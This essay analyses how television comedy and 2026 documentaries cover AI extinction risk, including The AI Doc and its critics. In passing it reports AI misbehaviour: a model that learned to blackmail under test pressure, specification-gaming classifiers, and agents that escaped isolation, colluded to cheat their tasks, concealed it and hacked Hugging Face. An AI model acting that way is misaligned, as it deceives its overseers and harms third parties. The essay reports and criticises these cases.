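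Journalists often reduce these qualifications to the word "godfather". CBS News used it in the titles of *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* and Hinton's 2023 and 2025 interviews. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* observes that the story behind the nickname has reached "mythic status", and that Hinton may now be more famous for his warning than for his research.

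The objection to the title is that viewers may trust the guest because of it, without hearing an argument. The programme then has less need to explain how a takeover would happen, and a 29-word answer from Hinton was enough for *60 Minutes*. The title also affects whose warnings seem important. On CNN in May 2023, Jake Tapper asked Hinton about Timnit Gebru, who had left Google after a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. Hinton replied that her concerns weren't as existentially serious as his. Gebru had helped measure the errors of face-analysis software, whereas the danger Hinton described was still a forecast.

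Few viewers can check a claim about neural networks, so they have to rely partly on who is speaking, as patients do with doctors. That is reasonable, and a guest's title does little harm if it gets them enough time to give reasons, as Hinton did in his 18 minutes on public television. But a patient whose doctors disagree has to ask them why, and an interviewer could also ask Hinton and LeCun why they disagree.

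## Late-night comedy and television satire on AI risk

American late-night programmes mix jokes with news and interviews, so a comedian can give a subject one line in a monologue or most of a half-hour show. Comedians have joked about AI wiping out humanity since at least 2014. They have mocked the machines, the executives who build them and the people who worry about them. The target matters because viewers can enjoy a joke about a hypocritical executive without learning whether the danger is real.

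### Hawking and the plug

On 15 June 2014 HBO showed John Oliver's interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking on *Last Week Tonight*. Hawking had recently written an article about AI with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Oliver quoted its line that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He left out the end of the sentence, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and asked whether this was a scientific argument or the pitch for an amazing film. Salon (2014) found the interview alternately amusing and "mind rattling".

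Hawking replied that AI "could design improvements to itself and outsmart us all", as quoted in Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver*. Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot. "You would lose," Hawking said. When Oliver proposed unplugging it, Hawking told an old story about scientists who build an intelligent computer and ask it whether there is a God. The computer answers, "There is now," and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off.

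Oliver makes himself the target by playing a man who thinks he could beat a superintelligence in a fight. The exchange lasts 76 seconds, according to the time stamps in Amara's *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver (HBO)*, a transcript of the extended version. Viewers hear that a machine might improve itself, overtake us and prevent us from switching it off, but not why it would want to, because the lightning bolt takes the place of a reason. Oliver then spends another half a minute asking whether a computer has taken over Hawking's voice.

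### Oliver's factory and the malignant ruler

Oliver returned to AI on 26 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and made it his main story. According to Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence*, he mentioned people worrying about an "AI apocalypse" and moved on to "other, more immediate dangers". He spent most of the segment on biased hiring software, false information and systems nobody can explain.

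He compared an AI system to a factory making Slim Jims, a dried meat snack, because we know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. The comparison is short and disgusting enough to be memorable, but it understates the problem. Someone at the factory knows how Slim Jims are made, whereas the developers of a neural network can inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

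Oliver's best example was a program researchers had trained to recognise skin cancer from 130,000 photographs. They found that it was far more likely to call a picture cancerous if it contained a ruler, because doctors often put a ruler beside a tumour to show its size. The program had learned that "rulers are malignant", which Oliver joked would be a better title for *The Crown*, the television drama about the British royal family.

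Suppose, for example, that 500 photographs show cancers and 500 show healthy skin, and that a ruler appears in 300 of the cancer photographs and 50 of the healthy ones. A program that looked only for rulers would classify 300 cancers and 450 healthy patches correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent, without having learned anything about skin. Its developers might be fairly pleased with that result, but in a clinic where the doctor photographed every mole beside a ruler, the program would diagnose cancer in everyone.

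The agent that kept going to the coin's old location had made much the same mistake. Oliver had therefore explained how training can produce a system that pursues something other than what its makers wanted, which most news reports on extinction left out. But he drew a reassuring lesson about the larger danger, saying that the problem with AI isn't that it's smart but that it's stupid in ways we can't always predict. That was a fair description of the systems of 2023 and a good reason to regulate hiring software. However, it is no reason to worry less about later systems, since a more capable machine with the wrong goal would be better at achieving it.

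Another joke in the segment was about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told the reporter Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive. Oliver imagined a review of a printer that "only occasionally cries out to the heavens for salvation". He added that the chatbot was just generating text and wasn't self-aware yet. He was right to doubt that such text was evidence of awareness, but a viewer could easily have thought he had also answered the argument for existential risk, which doesn't depend on AI being self-aware.

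By spring 2026 Oliver had made another segment, on chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (Nielsen, 2026), a note on a personal blog, describes a clip of a chief executive who was happy to make an AI "friend" rather than an AI doctor, because a friend only has to be entertaining and can go on sale before all its problems are fixed. Oliver replied that a company that doesn't wait to fix its product's problems is launching a product full of problems. His criticism of the executive was close to Tristan Harris's complaint about the rush to release.

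### *South Park* and the toast

Comedy Central broadcast "Deep Learning", *South Park*'s ChatGPT episode, on 8 March 2023. The boys use the program to answer their girlfriends' messages and write their schoolwork, and their teacher uses it to mark the work. Co-creator Trey Parker shares the writing credit with ChatGPT, which supplied part of the ending. Most of the jokes are about the users, although Stan, one of the boys, blames the technology companies in the end for rushing the product out. The characters let the program think and express affection for them because it saves effort, and no machine rebels. Their reliance on it is a small domestic version of the decline in E. M. Forster's story, which Russell discussed on the BBC.

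Jon Stewart covered AI on *The Daily Show* on 1 April 2024, soon after returning as its Monday host. He said that Apple had not let him discuss the subject on his previous programme (Morris 2024, *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence*). According to the A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story*, *The Daily Show* was good at this sort of material because it can cut together clips of many people repeating the same talking point.

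Stewart argued that AI companies were selling cures for disease and climate change while building tools to replace workers. He called this a "bait and switch" and attacked politicians for being unprepared, according to TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI 'Bait and Switch'*. After a clip of Mark Zuckerberg using AI to help make toast, he suggested that Zuckerberg work on the diseases and the climate, and "we'll hold down the fort on toast", as quoted in WebJosh's *That Doesn't Sound Good*. It is a good joke about advertising but weak evidence about the technology, because companies often demonstrate new products on easy tasks, and Oliver had already told his viewers that AI could predict the shapes of proteins.

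*The Daily Show* later had its correspondent Ronny Chieng interview people who worry about extinction, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford in December 2025. In a comment on MartinBerlin's (2025) forum post, *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI*, Wildeford wrote that Chieng had "a bit of a script" and improvised a lot, while Wildeford himself had no script and hadn't seen Chieng's. They did many takes, so Wildeford could adapt his answers, but the producers chose which ones to use. By early April 2026 Chieng had also interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who explained why he thought current AI posed a real extinction threat, according to TheTVDB's episode listing, *Sterling K. Brown*.

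### The jokes of September 2026

Extinction became a regular subject for comedians after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) and warned that AI could end humanity. Of the seven responses in the table, five aired on television. The Babylon Bee's *Anthropic Boasts They Will Kill Off Humanity Way Before OpenAI* (2026) was published only as text on the satirical website, and Josh Johnson's stand-up set appears to have been released only online.

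| Date | Comedian or outlet | Joke | Target | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Jimmy Fallon, *The Tonight Show* | President Trump can't beat AI because he can't beat Wordle | Trump | Television |
| 14 September | The Babylon Bee | Anthropic is proud that it will end humanity faster than OpenAI | AI companies | Online |
| 21 September | Jon Stewart, *The Daily Show* | Politicians would fear Claude if its name were Pedro | Politicians | Television |
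| 22 September | Josh Johnson | Researchers should say how AI would kill everyone | People who give warnings | Online |
| 26 September | Jane Wickline, *Saturday Night Live* | Dario Amodei begs people to stop the AI he is building | Executives | Television |
| 30 September | Jordan Klepper, *The Daily Show* | AI chiefs at the White House resemble a Last Supper of would-be Sons of God | Executives | Television |
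| 5 October | Jon Stewart, *The Daily Show* | A cuddly AI mascot turns threatening | AI companies | Television |

*Jimmy Fallon Mocks Trump for Suggesting He's the Solution to AI Concerns* (Ray, 2026) reports that Fallon was responding to Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a "strong and smart (High IQ!) president". Fallon's monologue used AI as an occasion for ordinary Trump jokes, and a viewer could learn almost nothing about AI from it.

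Stewart's Pedro joke makes more of an argument. He played clips of Republicans and Fox News presenters dismissing complaints that AI uses up resources, takes jobs and breaks into other people's systems, then clips of the same people making similar complaints about migrants. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* describes the montage. Stewart was accusing them of inconsistency, and the accusation holds whether or not AI can kill everyone.

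*SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* (Strange, 2026) describes a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Wickline played two sides of Amodei. One stammered and pleaded with the public to stop him, while the other, a Gollum-like inner voice, told him to lie. The real Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, and the sketch raises the question of why he keeps building AI. His usual answer is that less careful companies would build it anyway. Even if that is an excuse, his warnings about the danger could still be right.

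Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the sketch. Strange thought the public no longer believed "AI doom marketing". Combs (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live*, took it as a sign that worries about AI had entered the mainstream. Yann LeCun, who has long rejected those worries, replied to a clip of it with a row of laughing emojis, according to 凤凰网's *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026), a Chinese news report.

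An experiment suggests that this is common with satire. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert playing a conservative television pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Viewers of the Amodei sketch may likewise have kept the view of AI they started with.

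### Self-policing, killer robots and Johnson's demand

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House, where they signed an agreement that he said would let them "self-police". Welch (2026) reports in *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs* that Klepper took the phrase "morally binding" as proof that everyone was doomed. He complained that nobody could enforce the agreement.

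Stewart made the same complaint at greater length on 5 October. He asked why AI couldn't be slowed down instead of being regulated by people with a clear conflict of interest. He then played a clip of Senator Ted Cruz saying that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Boyle (2026) reports in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift* that Stewart offered a third option, "No killer robots". The reply draws attention to Cruz's assumption that no agreement with China was possible, but it doesn't address the hard part, which is how each country would check that the other was complying.

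The mascot came next, and The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* describes it as a version of the character that Meta uses for its Muse agent. It dances, asks for Stewart's power of attorney to make his life easier and, when he isn't charmed, threatens to get into the water systems and launch missiles. Stewart ended by saying that people had given up control to make writing emails a little easier. The first half of the sketch illustrates passive loss of control well. The threats are an example of active loss of control and, as with Hawking's lightning bolt, the machine has no stated reason for making them.

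Coxon, the guest that night, told Stewart about a real case in which OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face. Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and asked whether ten or fifteen people in the industry had spoken out (Previty, 2026, *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined*). Even though he had covered AI for years, Stewart had missed how widespread the worry was. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

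Johnson was the only one of the seven to make the people giving warnings his main target. He is a rotating host of *The Daily Show* and has over 7 million followers on social media, according to the University of Illinois. Young reports in *Josh Johnson is the new appointment viewing* that he writes a new set of about an hour at least once a week and posts it on YouTube on Tuesdays. Johnson demanded that researchers say how AI would kill everyone, and television interviewers should have done so more often. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with an unpredictable chess program is a reason not to insist on one exact method. But researchers should still explain why a system would act against people and what access it would need, and viewers can judge those answers.

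### Clips and cancelled programmes

Stewart's 2024 segment, posted as "The False Promises of AI", had one million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip*, though many of those views may have been short. His most publicised broadcast, his return to the programme that February, drew about 1.85 million television viewers across several channels. *Saturday Night Live* had around 8 million viewers an episode in 2024–25 by NBC's count, which includes streaming and delayed viewing.

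Clips matter more as the number of programmes falls. CBS ended *The Late Late Show* in 2023 and its replacement, *After Midnight*, in 2025. In May 2026 it ended *The Late Show*, which had averaged about 2.4 million viewers when the network announced the cancellation. OK!'s *When Political Clapbacks Become the Show, Entertainers Get New Material* (2026) quotes Jimmy Kimmel, another host, as saying that late-night television was "not just dying of natural causes". Programmes usually post monologues and interviews separately online, so many people who watched the mascot threaten Stewart probably never saw Coxon.

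### What viewers learn from political comedy

There is good evidence that people can learn from comedians. In 2011 Colbert set up a super PAC, a political fundraising committee, and used it on air to explain how such groups raise and spend money. *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (Bruce Hardy and colleagues, 2014) analysed a telephone survey of 1,232 American adults. People who watched Colbert knew more about campaign finance, even after the researchers accounted for viewers' use of other news. A survey can't rule out that people who already cared about the subject chose to watch. Colbert also covered campaign finance repeatedly over months, while most of the AI segments were single items.

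Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight (2017) avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning 288 adults to watch either a 2014 Oliver segment or an unrelated video. In the segment, Oliver staged a "statistically representative" climate debate between 97 scientists and three people who doubted climate change. Those who watched it became more certain that global warming was happening and that scientists agreed about it.

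This probably carries over to AI only in part, because the joke relied on a consensus. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were roughly split on whether extinction or something comparably bad was at least 10 per cent likely. An accurate version of Oliver's debate would divide the stage in half, and most people on the worried side would still expect humanity to survive. It could show viewers that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that the experts agree.

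The jokes of autumn 2026 were mostly about particular people, so an earlier experiment by Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris may be a better guide. In *The Daily Show Effect* (2006), they showed college students clips about the presidential candidates George W. Bush and John Kerry from either Stewart's programme or the CBS news, and showed a third group no clips. The students who watched Stewart rated both candidates lower and trusted the electoral system less, but felt more confident that they understood politics. If AI comedy works similarly, it will lower trust in Amodei and Trump without much changing how worried viewers are about extinction. Distrust could lead viewers to support regulation, or to dismiss the warnings as marketing.

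Humour can also weaken a message. In *All Joking Aside*, Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007) had students read political material by stand-up comedians and found that they paid close attention to it but discounted it as just a joke. They also found signs that some of the persuasive effect appeared later. Audiences may discount jokes about AI risk even more, because many people already associate AI with films.

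Comedians have had the clearest influence when they asked viewers to act. In June 2014 Oliver asked his audience to send comments on internet regulation to the Federal Communications Commission, and so many did that its comment system had trouble handling the volume. In 2023 he said AI systems should be explainable and praised the European Union's draft law, but he didn't name anyone for his American viewers to contact.

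## The AI Doc and rival documentaries of 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* lasts 104 minutes, so it had room for more of the argument for existential risk than comedians, who usually had time for only one piece of it. Its interviewees include the heads of three leading AI companies and people who think those companies may kill everyone. It opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026, whereas *Do You Trust This Computer?* had opened in one. Most critics liked it, but few people bought tickets. A linguist who appears in the film gave it one of its harshest reviews.

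### How the film was made

Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, produced it with Shane Boris, Diane Becker and Ted Tremper. AI Directory reports that the distributor Focus Features bought the worldwide rights in October 2024, fifteen months before the premiere.

Roher and the producers give different accounts of how the project began. In the film, Roher tells Sam Altman that he had been playing with an image generator, which terrified and impressed him. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the producers have said that Tristan Harris approached them after ChatGPT's release and that they chose the subject after watching *The A.I. Dilemma*. Both accounts may be true, but the second matters more for judging the film because Harris is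 one of its main speakers and his Center for Humane Technology runs its campaign.

Roher and Tyrell were both about to become fathers, and Roher built the film around his wife's pregnancy. The team recorded more than 40 interviews, according to Particle News, and illustrated them with Roher's drawings and handmade stop-motion animation. Chris Paine had used old science fiction clips to show machines that didn't exist yet, and Roher still cuts to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* when an interviewee predicts a robot uprising.

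### Four rounds of interviews

Pulliam-Moore (2026), reviewing the film for The Verge in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, describes four acts that follow Roher's changing mood. Roher begins with people who fear extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky talks calmly of humanity's "abrupt extermination". Tristan Harris says he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school" (quoted in Tallerico, 2026, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*). Another speaker compares humans to ants in the path of a new freeway, as Sam Harris and Elon Musk had done years before.

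Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, then tells him she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to the optimists. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Reid Hoffman tell him that this is an ideal time to become a parent. The optimists promise a personal tutor for every student and a medical expert in every home. One expects people to have AI chips in their brains by the 2030s. Roher mentions his father's cancer treatment and hopes AI might help.

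These promises don't rebut the first group's argument. A machine that could cure cancer might also escape control, and its ability to do difficult research would make it more dangerous if it did. To rebut Yudkowsky, an optimist would have to say which step of his argument fails, as Yann LeCun has tried to do. Roher sets the benefits against the dangers, so the two groups seem to disagree about one question when they are mostly answering different ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the film, writes in *Movie Review* that Roher was "somewhat fooled" at this stage.

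The third group includes the journalist Karen Hao and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Here Roher's guests explain that language models find patterns in huge amounts of data, and that companies rely on badly paid workers to process it. Pulliam-Moore thought this part was much stronger than the first two but too rushed. Muldowney and Bender (2026) point out in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* that many of its clips come from interviews Roher had already used. His journey from one camp to the next is therefore partly an effect of the editing.

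Roher concludes that the heads of the AI companies have all the power, so he asks to interview them. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Musk accepted but never turned up. According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*, Altman tells Roher that he isn't scared of a child growing up alongside AI, though it unsettles him a little that children will never be smarter than AI. When Roher asks him to promise that everything will be fine, Altman replies, "That is impossible."

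That is the most useful answer the film got from an executive. It is also more candid than Altman's reply when the Senate asked about his worst fear, but he again doesn't say what might go wrong.

Roher ends up as an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes both the danger and the promise seriously and thinks people can still influence the outcome. Tristan Harris delivers the closing appeal, and a QR code sends viewers to a website. According to Reality TV World, experts in the film suggest five ways to get involved. Roher gives viewers much more to do than Paine, who ended his film by complaining in a caption that AI was almost unregulated.

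### Should anyone have a child?

Roher asks his guests whether they would recommend having a child now. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* reports that the pessimists say no and the chief executives say yes. The question makes an abstract danger personal, and viewers can follow the answers without understanding p(doom).

But it is a poor measure of the guests' beliefs. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 15 per cent might still have a child, because the child would probably live a full life. Someone else might decide against having one because of climate change or the cost of housing. The executives also have a financial reason to sound cheerful, which TheWrap's reviewer thought Roher should have confronted.

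Silverstein reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Altman's answer, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March," drew something between a laugh and a gasp at the premiere. Altman became a father in 2025, so he must have said this before March of that year, at least twelve months before the film reached cinemas. Roher admits on screen that his conversations will feel out of date by then.

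### Tickets and streams

The AI Doc premiered at the Sundance festival in Utah on 27 January 2026. In March it took $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over its two-week run, according to The Numbers, a box-office database. The opening averaged $822 per cinema. At ten dollars a ticket, these figures imply about 82 people per cinema over the three-day opening and about 127,000 people over the whole run.

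If everyone who saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas stayed to the end, they watched about 13 million minutes. The 1.4 million viewings that Paine's producers claimed would come to 109 million minutes, so Musk's free weekend probably gave a less polished film a much larger audience. Tristan Harris had told the Associated Press he hoped *The AI Doc* would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary, took about $24 million in American cinemas, nearly 20 times as much as *The AI Doc*.

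Most viewers have probably seen the film at home. It went on sale online on 14 April and later streamed on Peacock, an American service, but no viewing figures have emerged for either. It was on Netflix by 15 September but didn't make any of the next three weekly top-ten lists of English-language films. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) shows that the tenth film had about 2.2 million views in the week of 14 September. The tenth film had 2.5 million views the next week and 2.4 million the week after.

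*The AI Doc* therefore had fewer than about 7.1 million Netflix views in those three weeks. It could still have reached far more people on Netflix than in cinemas, since even a tenth of that number would be more than five times the cinema audience. The film was unavailable on Netflix in some countries. It clearly wasn't a hit on the scale of *The Social Dilemma*, even allowing for the looser rule Netflix used to count that film's 38 million households.

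### Why the reviews were good, and what the critics missed in it

Rotten Tomatoes counts 89 per cent of 53 reviews of *The AI Doc* as positive, compared with 69 per cent of 13 for Paine's film. The site's summary of the reviews calls *The AI Doc* a "balanced inquiry" that weighs the risks with humanity. The score doesn't measure how enthusiastic the critics were. Metacritic, which averages reviewers' marks, gave the film 51 out of 100 after four early reviews. Ty Burr, who gave it two and a half stars out of four, called it useful "as far as it goes" and wanted it to go much further.

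Tallerico liked the film because Roher is more interested in starting a conversation than in settling one. His main complaint was that Roher doesn't press the optimists on who would pay for the tutors and doctors they envision for everyone, though rich people have usually had life-changing technology first. Mowshowitz called the film "a brilliant piece of work" and thought it succeeded because Roher's fear was real. He also thought Roher had become afraid for simplified versions of the right reasons, which is about as much as a film for newcomers can achieve.

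Pulliam-Moore criticized Roher for having too much access and too little thought, and found his questions to Altman and Amodei soft. By March, Altman was under attack for a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, while Amodei had spent weeks resisting the Pentagon's demands for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Roher couldn't have foreseen either dispute when he recorded the interviews. But he could have asked both men what they would refuse to build, and their answers would have stayed relevant longer than answers about how they felt about the future.

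Pulliam-Moore also argued that talk of doom advertises AI companies, making the first half of the film a long commercial. Altman and Amodei may well benefit from sounding as though they control something immensely powerful. As with the earlier television warnings, the charge fits Yudkowsky much less well.

### Bender's complaint

Emily Bender, a computational linguist who doubts that language models understand anything, agreed to take part because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and her co-author, Decca Muldowney, call the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". In their view, people who predict extinction and people who predict utopia both mistakenly treat an imaginary technology as if it were nearly here.

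Bender's objection to the film's structure is more serious than a complaint about soft questions. Roher puts extinction at one end of a scale and utopia at the other, then settles somewhere between them. Bender rejects that scale and wants people to look at what companies are doing now, including training their systems on stolen images and exploiting workers. A compromise between Yudkowsky and Hoffman leaves out her position, even though she is in the film.

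Muldowney and Bender also object that Roher leaves false statements uncorrected. One guest says that AI can make pictures "from scratch", but image generators depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another says that AI can learn the patterns of the whole universe just as a language model learns that a full stop goes at the end of a sentence. They are right about both, and Roher could have corrected the first with a caption. They are less convincing when they call extinction an imaginary problem. The fact that a machine doesn't exist yet is no reason to ignore it, since anyone who thought in 2020 that AI couldn't soon do original mathematics would have been wrong within a few years.

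### Three disputed claims

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had already attacked *The Social Dilemma* and *The A.I. Dilemma*, accuses Roher in Techdirt of false balance, meaning that he presents baseless claims as equal to well-supported ones, as broadcasters once did with climate change. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, whereas the AI Impacts surveys found that AI researchers are divided about extinction. The film does misrepresent that division, though. The typical researcher in those surveys put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, but viewers first meet people who are far more pessimistic, then people who sound hardly worried at all.

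She also disputes three particular claims:

- **Blackmail.** Roher asks whether anybody taught Claude to blackmail an employee, and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, replies that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put strong pressure on the model. Ladish is right that nobody trained it to blackmail people, but a viewer needed to hear about the pressure to judge how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.
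- **Sandwiches.** Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, a line Yoshua Bengio had also used at TED. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and much else already cover AI. She is right about the literal claim. However, most of those laws apply after somebody has been harmed, and no federal law makes a developer pass a safety test before releasing a model.
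- **Water.** Hao says that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a figure for water use in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. In Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses 29 billion. A small share of a county's water could still matter to one town, but the film gives viewers no numbers with which to tell.

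The water claim came from a critic of the industry and concerned a present harm, so Roher's failure to check facts helped more than just the people who fear extinction.

Weiss-Blatt's best point is about Tristan Harris, whom the film places between the two camps. Harris's Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The grant doesn't make Harris wrong, but viewers should have known about it before treating him as impartial.

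Weiss-Blatt is less fair about Harris's views on medicine. In the film, Harris is visibly moved when Roher talks about his father, and she contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which, she says, Harris argued against using AI to treat cancer. He actually said he wouldn't have accepted a cure for his mother if the world would go extinct a year later. Almost anyone would refuse that trade, but people disagree about whether AI presents it.

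In Roher's partial defence, he presents himself throughout as a frightened father who knows very little, and a lay viewer may learn more from watching him react than from an expert's cross-examination. But an interviewer who starts a project ignorant can still check what he was told before finishing it. Roher, Tyrell and Kwan discussed their work alongside the director of a rival documentary in the Sundance Institute's *Beyond the Hype*, a recorded session for film-makers.

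### *Ghost in the Machine*

That director was Valerie Veatch, whose *Ghost in the Machine* also played at Sundance in January. Her project, like Roher's, began with an AI tool that makes pictures. OpenAI invited her and other artists to try Sora, its video generator, and she was horrified by its racist and sexist output and by the company's lack of interest when she complained. She then began reading about the past instead of asking people about the future, as Roher did.

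She interviewed about three dozen historians, philosophers, sociologists and others, and found archive footage of John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. Her film traces machine learning back to statistics, and statistics to the eugenicists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who wanted to rank people and breed the supposedly better ones. It then turns to the labour and environmental damage behind AI today. The Sundance Film Festival describes the film as exposing the human exploitation "without which AI would not function".

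Bender also appears in this film and much prefers it. She and Muldowney praise its research and the time it gives viewers to think. One reviewer said the film was already out of date, and they reply that history stays relevant even when companies change their marketing.

They are right, though the history can't settle every question about AI. Doctors test vaccines with statistical methods that eugenicists developed, and the vaccines work. Likewise, a shameful origin can't show whether a very capable machine would resist correction. It does give viewers good reason to be suspicious when somebody ranks minds along a single line, as Nick Bostrom did at TED with his village idiot and Ed Witten. Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on that ranking, since a machine can be dangerous without being "smarter" than people in every sense.

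Veatch's account of power is also relevant to existential risk. If a few companies decide what to build and who bears the consequences, they will also decide how much danger everybody else must accept. A viewer could leave her film thinking extinction is far-fetched and still want the same limits on those companies as someone who had watched Roher's.

### Holt's founders

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on 6 June. In *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review*, Weitzman (2026) writes that Holt interviewed scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who had dramatically changed their minds about AI. The film opens with Geoffrey Hinton, aged 78, enjoying nature. Hinton then says that his main mission now is to warn people. Weitzman found the film enlightening and ominous, and thought the people who had made and spread AI might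 be scarier than the technology.

A change of mind is better evidence than a lifelong opinion, because it suggests that someone responded to new information even though it hurt their pride. But choosing guests because they changed their minds can mislead viewers. Suppose that out of 100 pioneers, ten became much more worried, five became less worried and 85 didn't change their minds. A film about the ten would be accurate in every interview and would still give the impression that the whole field had become much more worried. A fair count would also include LeCun, who has known the same facts as Hinton and hasn't changed his mind.

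### The campaign and its results

An impact campaign began with the release of *The AI Doc*. The Center for Humane Technology offers viewers a discussion guide, an "AI Roadmap" and membership of what it calls the Human Movement. Its unusually varied allies include the Center for AI Safety, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, a group of engaged Buddhists and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington.

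The roadmap has seven principles, including safety testing before products reach the public, legal liability for companies, and a ban on designing AI to imitate people. Such broad demands help keep the alliance together, but few address the danger that frightened Roher. A viewer who joined because of Yudkowsky would find little about machines that nobody can control. Testing a product before its sale wouldn't stop a system from escaping while its developer was still training it. Even the call for international limits is based on the risk that someone will use AI as a weapon or for surveillance.

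When the film reached Netflix, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked supporters to share it with five people and hold screenings. If one in ten of the people they told watched it and told five more, each viewer would bring in half a new viewer on average, and the audience would double and then stop growing. It would keep growing only if more than one in five did so.

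There is little evidence of the film's results. Tristan Harris spoke about AI and the film at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome in May, according to a nun who commented on the Center's announcement. The announcement doesn't include the number of screenings or new members, and no law or company policy can be traced to the film. By contrast, researchers could measure how much error rates fell after Joy Buolamwini named particular companies, because she had asked for something specific. The Center says it wants to create "massive public pressure", which is much harder to attribute to one documentary, especially in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

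### New attention in the autumn, and a hack on film

The film came to Netflix about a week after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Its subject was suddenly getting wide news coverage, and people who had missed the film in March could now watch it at home. Sousa (2026), in *Novo documentário da Netflix olha para o apocalipse da IA com otimismo*, described it to Brazilian readers as optimistic about the AI apocalypse, although Roher himself no longer sounded very optimistic.

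On 8 October, more than six months after the film opened in cinemas, Roher and Tristan Harris appeared on the American news programme Democracy Now!. The programme said that hacks by AI systems and other incidents since the release had further alarmed people who study the subject. Roher said, "I'm really scared," and described struggling to keep what he had learned from taking over his life. Harris said the race between companies would change once each feared a disaster for everyone more than losing to a rival.

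Suppose that skipping safety work raises a company's chance of winning a prize worth 100 points by 30 percentage points, and raises the chance of a shared disaster by 5 percentage points. The company's expected gain is 30 points, and its expected loss is 5 per cent of whatever it would lose in the disaster. It should do the safety work if it values its loss in a disaster at more than 600 points, six times the prize. So Harris is right that enough fear can end the race, but the fear must be about the company's own contribution to the risk. An executive who believes a rival will cause the disaster anyway can be terrified and still see no reason to slow down.

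Four days later Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film in its *Instadocs* series. It reconstructs the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI researchers had created. According to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), the agents began without access to the internet or to one another, but they escaped, worked together to cheat on their assigned tasks, and tried to hide what they had done. Hundreds of them took about 17,000 actions in two days.

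In 2018, nobody could tell Paine's crew what advanced AI would look like. *AI Gone Wild* had a recorded event to animate, and it had both a victim and an investigator to interview: Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and Ryan Greenblatt of the evaluation group METR. Earlier films about superintelligence had no victim or investigator because the harm they described was still in the future.

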